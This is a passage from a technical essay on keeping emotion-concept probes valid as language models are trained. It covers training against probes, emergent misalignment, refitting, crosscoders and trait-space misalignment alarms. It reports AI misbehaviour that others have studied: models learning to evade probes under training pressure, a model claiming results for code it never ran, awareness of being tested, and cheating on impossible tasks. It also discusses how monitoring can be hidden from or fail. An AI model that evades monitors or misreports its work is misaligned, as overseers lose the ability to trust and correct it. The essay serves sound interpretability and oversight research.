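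| What chose the preferred replies | Toxic replies after training | New probes' AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

The model wrote toxic replies 23% of the time before training, so all three versions helped. Toxicity was least readable after training on text alone, though people who worry about training on probes might expect the opposite. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferences based on probe scores encourage a model to keep the distinction the probes detect. But they ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy. The classifier version also left the fewest toxic replies, and if those were milder, they would be harder to detect even if nothing was hidden.

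The claim that concealment would spread relies on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with none before. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites this case and argues by analogy that teaching a model to deny its own preferences would make it less honest about other things.

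Calm replies aren't obviously dishonest in this way. A receptionist who stays polite with a rude visitor isn't lying, and Gemma's training rewarded composure during puzzles rather than false answers about its state. Training a model to say "I'm not frustrated" when asked would be closer to the insecure-code case, at least if the model had an active representation of its own frustration. An experiment could train one model to stay composed and another to deny frustration, then give both an unrelated honesty test, such as MASK.

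Soligo and colleagues share the concern about concealment, particularly for more capable models. They think Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest it can't strategically manage what it shows when its internal representations are strong, but that a more capable model might. They also warn against suppressing emotion in a model's written reasoning, where it may be a useful warning sign. They would rather prevent the instability earlier in post-training, while Sofroniew and colleagues suggest adding more examples of healthy emotional regulation to pretraining data.

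### Should interpretability stay out of training?

Some safety researchers oppose any training on interpretability signals, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls "the most forbidden technique". They argue mainly that developers need a test the model hasn't been trained on. Developers already train on behaviour, so a model's internal states may be the best remaining place to look for problems that its behaviour doesn't show. If developers also train on internal states and the warning signs disappear, they can't tell whether the problem is gone or hidden.

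Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, accepts that this is the strongest concern but thinks researchers should test it. All training rewards an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internal states. Some things developers care about may even be easier to specify internally, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. Nanda also doubts that today's interpretability tools are reliable enough to serve as a final test.

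Critics replying to the essay worried less about research than about what companies would do with it. One argued that a company will use a technique that seems to stop reward hacking unless somebody has shown that it hides the problem. Nanda replied that testing for this would be easy and should be a high priority, although finding some hidden information wouldn't settle whether the technique was worth using.

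Nanda was more concerned about regularly retrained probes than frozen ones. After training against a frozen probe, researchers can probably fit another. But repeatedly retraining the probe puts pressure on what Nanda calls "the property of being probeable", and might eventually leave no readable direction.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supports only half of this. New probes worked after training against frozen ones, as Nanda expected, but they worked about equally well after training against a single updated or refitted probe. When the model was trained against 16 non-linear probes refitted from scratch, the new probes' AUROC dropped slightly, from 0.88 to 0.84 in Mistral and from 0.89 to 0.86 in Llama, and some later layers became harder to read. The paper concludes that training on interpretability signals needn't prevent later monitoring, and presents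 this as evidence against a blanket ban rather than proof that the method is safe.

The evidence comes from fairly light training. The harmfulness experiments used at most 50 training steps of 16 prompts each, or 800 replies in total, and the researchers leave open what stronger pressure would do. Wehner and Fritz describe mixed results from two other studies. Cundy and Gleave found that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. Gupta and Jenner found that models trained with reinforcement learning evaded linear probes but not some more complex probes.

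The new probes were also the same kind as those used in training, and were fitted to the same kind of examples. A company that trained against a linear "desperate" probe and then checked the model with another one, fitted to the same stories, would mostly repeat the same test. Nanda doesn't know whether such training would stop other kinds of tools from working, such as activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations.

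## How can labels be kept valid as training continues?

Developers have to maintain a label even if they never train on it, because ordinary training can change the representation it depends on. They can refit the label, translate it, limit how much the model changes, or stop using fixed words.

### Refitting on an anchor set

A full refit would repeat every step of the extraction on each checkpoint's own activations, as Hollowell did for each of the six Gemma 2 models. Hollowell ran the same stories and neutral dialogues through every model, and the six fits shared only those texts. For a series of checkpoints, the texts would be the anchor set.

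Suppose all the frightening stories in an anchor set are about burglars, and the direction labeled "fear" rotates by 40 degrees between one checkpoint and the next. Suppose also that by the third checkpoint, the model no longer represents bad medical news as frightening.

| Checkpoint | Average burglar story | Frozen score, burglars | Refitted score, burglars | Refitted score, medical message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
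| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second | (0.77, 0.64) | 0.77 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Third | (0.17, 0.98) | 0.17 | 1 | 0 |

Refitting follows the rotation perfectly but gives no hint that "fear" has stopped covering medical news, because the anchor set contains none.

Adding medical messages to the anchor set would reveal the change. But if researchers add them only at the third checkpoint, the direction will move partly because the texts are different. They should also refit the direction at the earlier checkpoints using the enlarged set, which is a good reason to save those checkpoints.

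They should also compare each new direction with the first one as well as the previous one. A direction that turns 10 degrees at every checkpoint has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its predecessor, which looks stable. After nine steps in the same plane, it is at right angles to the first direction.

It's tempting to stop refitting once the changes become small. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, proposes a stopping rule for a related problem, which is how small text classifiers change the words they rely on during fine-tuning. Let D(t) be the average change in the ranking of words by importance between epoch t − 1 and epoch t, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, measured on 500 fixed examples. A classifier counts as stable at the first epoch for which

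(D(t) + D(t+1)) / 2 ≤ median of D(2), D(3), D(4) and D(5)

Every setting counted as stable at epoch 3, but the rule always gives this result when the changes keep shrinking. At epoch 3, it compares the average of D(3) and D(4) with the median of all four changes. These are equal when the changes keep shrinking, because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two. A limit chosen before training would be more informative.

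Stability also doesn't make a label right. In a second experiment, Dhayalkar gave 80% of the training examples a marker that revealed the answer. The classifiers relied on the marker most at about the point where they met the rule's criterion for stability.

### Translating old vectors into new ones

If training turns all the emotion vectors together, researchers can work out the rotation from some emotions and apply it to the rest. They look for the rotation R and the single scale s that minimise

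Σ ‖s R a(e) − b(e)‖²

where a(e) is the old vector for emotion e, b(e) is the new one, and the sum covers the emotions used for fitting. R may include a reflection, but it can't stretch or bend the arrangement.

For example, suppose "anger" moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), and "joy" moves from (0, −1) to (−0.8, −0.6). Only one rotation fits both:

(x, y) → (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y)

It predicts that "fear" has moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8). If the refitted "fear" vector is there too, fear has moved along with the other emotions. If the refitted vector is at (0, −1), its similarity with the prediction is only 0.8, so fear has also moved relative to anger and joy. A cosine between the old and refitted "fear" vectors couldn't separate these two kinds of movement.

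Hollowell tested such maps between all the Gemma 2 models in October 2026. He or she split the 171 emotions into five random groups, fitted each map on four of them, and used it to predict the vectors for the emotions in the fifth. For each prediction, Hollowell ranked all 171 real vectors in the target model by how close they were to it. A rank of 1 means the right emotion's vector was the closest.

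The median rank was 1 for every pair of models, and only one prediction missed across fifteen pairs. From the 2-billion-parameter base model to the 27-billion one, all 171 predictions ranked first, with a median similarity of 0.972 to the correct vector. The pairs include the base and tuned versions of each model, which are the study's closest equivalent to two checkpoints of one training run.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the arrangement comes from the stories' vocabulary. Maps between vectors built only from token embeddings, before any layer had run, also ranked every emotion first. A random split also usually leaves close relatives of each emotion in the fitting groups, and "afraid" is easier to predict if the map was fitted on "scared".

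The method also saves little work, because researchers need new vectors for most of the emotions to fit the map, and by then they have already refitted most of their labels. It's more useful for updating an old label whose examples have been lost, or for finding the few emotions that moved differently from the rest. Researchers could also fit a map on unlabelled activations, as Xing and colleagues did. Their translations were only partly accurate, but they were translating between separately trained models, which is harder than translating between checkpoints of one model.

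Neither kind of map can detect a change in coverage, because a translated "fear" vector may match the refitted one exactly and still miss medical messages.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns from two or more models at once. For two checkpoints, it takes their activations for the same token, h₁ and h₂, and computes one shared list of features:

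z = f(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + b)

It then reconstructs each activation separately:

ĥ₁ = D₁z + c₁

ĥ₂ = D₂z + c₂

Training minimises

‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + λ Σ z(i) (‖d₁(i)‖ + ‖d₂(i)‖)

where d₁(i) and d₂(i) are the directions that feature i adds at the two checkpoints. The last term keeps most features inactive, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

A feature keeps its identity across two checkpoints because it has the same activity level, z(i), in both, though its direction can differ between them. If a "fear" feature has the direction (1, 0) in the first checkpoint and (0.77, 0.64) in the second, an activity of 2 adds (2, 0) to the first reconstruction and (1.54, 1.28) to the second. The feature keeps its label, and the angle between the two directions measures how far it has rotated.

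Crosscoders could also reveal a change in coverage. If the second checkpoint no longer represents medical news as frightening, a single shared "fear" feature would reconstruct one of the two activations badly on medical messages. The crosscoder can reduce this error by splitting "fear" into two features: a shared one for burglars, and one for medical news whose direction has almost zero length at the second checkpoint. Unlike an anchor set, this method works even if nobody thought of medical news in advance, although the training texts must include some.

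The penalty can also produce false alarms. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 and a length of 0.1 at one checkpoint, and λ is 0.2. Setting that length to zero adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the reconstruction error but cuts the penalty by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the crosscoder would treat a weak concept as missing. Barez and colleagues also list splitting, duplication and instability between training runs as known problems of sparse autoencoders, and crosscoders could easily have the same ones. A "fear" feature may therefore split even when the model hasn't changed.

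No published study appears to have used a crosscoder to track emotion concepts through training. Doing so would also require retraining or extending the crosscoder for each new checkpoint and rechecking the feature names.

### Using movement as a warning

Developers can't do all this after every few training steps, so they need a quick way to tell when a closer check is worthwhile. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated ones.

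They used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. They took the difference in average activations between the two sets as the trait's direction. They computed these directions once, before fine-tuning, and kept them fixed.

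Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured

movement along trait t = (h̄(k) − h̄(0)) · d(t) / ‖h̄(0)‖

where h̄(k) is the average activation at checkpoint k, h̄(0) is the average before training, and d(t) is the trait's direction. A statistical model learned to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. Its training data came from earlier fine-tuning runs in which the researchers had measured that rate directly. The alarm went off when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

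On three new datasets and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the alarm missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven non-safety directions, including warmth and humour, missed 36.9%. These results suggest that emotion vectors might also work poorly as an alarm, although Nghiem and colleagues didn't test "fear" or "desperate".

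The pattern of movement mattered more than the distance. Using a fourth dataset, the researchers trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, the harmless training moved the model 72% as far as the dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment was 21% as high. With an alarm based on distance alone, it would be hard to tell the two kinds of training apart.

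The alarm rarely gave early warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the behaviour crossed the 6% line four times, at the same checkpoint sixteen times, and afterwards four times. Its performance also depended on the training set-up. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the alarm missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards. It failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration didn't fix this.

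A frozen label can be useful here even if its meaning changes. Nghiem and colleagues use the seven directions together as a coordinate system and warn against interpreting them as separate probes, so movement along "honesty" needn't mean that the model has become less honest. Similarly, if the representations of neutral prompts move far along a frozen "fear" vector, developers should refit and test the label before concluding anything about fear.

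### Holding the labelled directions still

Instead of following the model, developers could discourage it from moving. One way is to add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × average of (new score − old score)²

The average covers all labels and anchor texts, and both scores use the frozen vectors. Training against a label pushes its score down, whereas this penalty resists change in either direction.

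The cost depends on whether the task needs the movement that the penalty discourages. Suppose the task loss is (m − 1)², where m is how far the model moves along "fear", so the task needs m = 1. With the penalty λm², the best compromise is

m = 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model moves half as far as the task requires, and the task loss is 0.25. With λ = 4, it moves a fifth of the required distance, and the loss is 0.64. If the task only needs movement at right angles to "fear", the penalty does not increase the task loss.

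There should usually be room for such movement, since 171 emotion vectors span less than 4% of the 4,608 dimensions in the largest Gemma 2 model. But Nghiem and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves models mostly along a few directions. In each of their models, five directions accounted for at least 96.9% of the differences between runs. If one of those directions overlaps with the emotion vectors, the penalty could substantially hinder fine-tuning. Developers can check for overlap with a short unconstrained run before they choose λ.

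A more drastic option is to train only the layers after the one where the label is read, so that the activations at that layer can't change for a given text. But this can make the training ineffective. When Soligo and colleagues trained only Gemma's last 20 layers, which would not have changed the activations used for a label read two-thirds of the way through the model, its frustration hardly fell.

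Either constraint can also preserve mistakes. If an early checkpoint gives the Tylenol overdose message a low "fear" score, penalizing changes to that score makes it harder for the model to learn that the dose is dangerous. A penalty also covers only the anchor texts, so the model's representation of other frightening situations can still change. No published experiment appears to have measured these problems for emotion labels. For now, refitting seems the better choice because it updates the label to fit the model without changing the training.

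### Readers that write in ordinary language

A probe can only score words on its list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a natural language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation. It could describe a model as "looking for a way to hide the failed test" when the nearest emotion label on the list is "nervous".

For the September 2026 system card of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a Claude model use such a reader to look for differences between the descriptions and what the model under investigation had written. Claude grouped the findings and people reviewed them. In one coding session, the model under investigation reported that a new strategy for a computer game "wins decisively" in its runs. The description of its activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session".

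This description is easy to check because the model had no tools for running code in that session. Descriptions of emotions usually can't be checked against an independent record. If a reader describes a polite assistant as frustrated, it may have detected frustration or produced a plausible story about an assistant with a difficult user.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty with texts whose emotions people have already agreed on. They could also give the reader activations from a different conversation. If its descriptions still fit the original transcript, they come from something other than the activations. The people or models who judge the descriptions shouldn't see the transcript, since it could influence how they interpret vague phrases.

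A free-text reader can also go out of date, because it learned to describe one particular model's activations and further training can change what those activations mean. All the activations in Anthropic's analysis came from an early checkpoint, whereas the welfare tests in the same card used the final model. The descriptions are evidence about the early checkpoint, and the analysis would have to be repeated on the final model to show whether they still apply.

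### How Anthropic compares its models

In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic writes that its emotion probes are "calculated in the same manner across models". This suggests that Anthropic fits new vectors for each model, although it doesn't say so directly. It averages related emotions into six groups (sadness, fear, anger, urgency, joy and tranquillity) and subtracts each group's average score on neutral factual questions.

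Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's probe scores for negative emotions were lower on questions about the model's own circumstances than on messages from mildly distressed users. The same was true of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but the gap was smaller in Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers comparing scores between kinds of prompt within one model more valid than comparing the size of scores between models. It also has no robust evidence that the probes have the same implications for welfare in every model.

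That caution is justified, and it applies to the size of the gap too. Subtracting a neutral average removes an offset but leaves differences in scale. Suppose the results for two models were:

| Score | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about circumstances | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Distressed users | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sad stories in the anchor set | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The gap between the first two rows halves, from 0.4 in the older model to 0.2 in the newer one. But it is 40% of the sad-story score in both models, so the newer model may simply have a shorter scale. Dividing the gap by that anchor score would make such comparisons fairer.

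Anthropic also had a language model rate the emotional tone of the replies. Opus 4.8 averaged 6.2 out of 10, below Opus 4.7 at 6.8 and Mythos Preview at 7.2. These ratings fit the probe results, but a reply's tone isn't an independent measure of the emotion concepts behind it.

Prompts also have to stay the same. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, probes on Mythos 5 gave higher scores for joy and tranquillity, and lower scores for sadness and fear, when the question was introduced as coming from Anthropic's welfare team. A new introduction could therefore make a model look happier even if the model itself hasn't changed.

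Later cards give emotion probes less prominence. Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 still has a section on them, but neither the July card for Claude Opus 5 nor the September one lists such a section. The newest card, for Mythos 5.2, compares versions by judging their internal readouts. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the readouts connect a state to something the model did (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

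An increase like this could come from a change in the model, in the tools that read its activations, or in the judge. The scale also combines whether a state is present with whether it affects behaviour. If developers used the scale for "fear", a model that was frightened just as often but acted on its fear less would score lower.

Developers already collect some of the data needed to track emotion labels through training. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled 2,000 transcripts at regular intervals during post-training, kept the mix of tasks constant, and had a language model judge the transcripts' emotional tone. Outbursts of frustration became rarer by the end. Refitting emotion probes at the same checkpoints would have shown whether the internal frustration scores fell too.

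### A routine for three checkpoints

Suppose developers want to use the label "desperate" to monitor both coding sessions and messages from users, and have saved checkpoints A, B and C. At A, they record the layer, text position and alarm threshold. They fit the label on an anchor set and scale it so that neutral texts average 0 and desperate stories average 1. At B and C, they run both the frozen label from A and a refitted one.

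They then collect fresh texts and ask people who haven't seen any scores to label them. The set should include near misses, such as a chef who's in a hurry but not desperate. They run all three checkpoints on the same fresh texts, because otherwise a drop at C might only mean the latest texts were harder. Each row of fresh cases below has 100 texts, and all the numbers are invented.

| Check | A | B | C |
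|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the direction at A | 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Anchor stories, frozen score | 1 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Anchor stories, refitted score | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Desperate coding sessions detected, frozen label | 90 | 61 | 52 |
| Desperate coding sessions detected, refitted label | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Desperate user messages detected, refitted label | 86 | 85 | 31 |
| Near misses wrongly flagged, refitted label | 8 | 9 | 8 |
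| Cheating on impossible tasks, no steering | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| Cheating, steered with the refitted vector | 70% | 66% | 63% |
| Cheating, steered with random vectors | 33% | 31% | 29% |

At B, the label has rotated. The frozen version misses many coding sessions that the refitted one catches, so the developers should switch to the refitted version. The refitted label's fall from 90 to 89 is well within the margin of error, which is about six points for a result of 90 out of 100.

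At C, the anchor stories look fine, but the refitted label misses most of the desperate user messages. It still works on coding sessions, and steering with it still increases cheating much more than steering with random vectors does. So the concept seems to have stopped covering some of its old cases while keeping its effect on behaviour, a change that the cosine of 0.71 alone doesn't show.

The developers should decide how to respond to such results before they see them. They could reasonably replace the frozen label once its detection rate on fresh cases is at least 10 percentage points below the refitted label's. If the refitted label detects less than 80% of any kind of text, or wrongly flags more than 15% of the near misses, they would add examples of the problem texts to the anchor set, refit every checkpoint, and test again on a new batch. If the label fails again, they would retire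 it for that kind of text. They would retire it completely if it fails on every kind of text or if another word, such as "stuck", fits the same cases better. If steering no longer beats random vectors, they can still use the label to describe passages but shouldn't treat it as a cause of cheating.

Those limits are judgement calls, and a monitor for dangerous behaviour would need stricter ones than a research tool. In this example, the developers would add desperate user messages to the anchor set and try once more. If the new label detects only 50 of the next 100 such messages, they should restrict "desperate" to coding sessions from C onwards. They can keep the scores for user messages at A and B, since the label passed its checks there.
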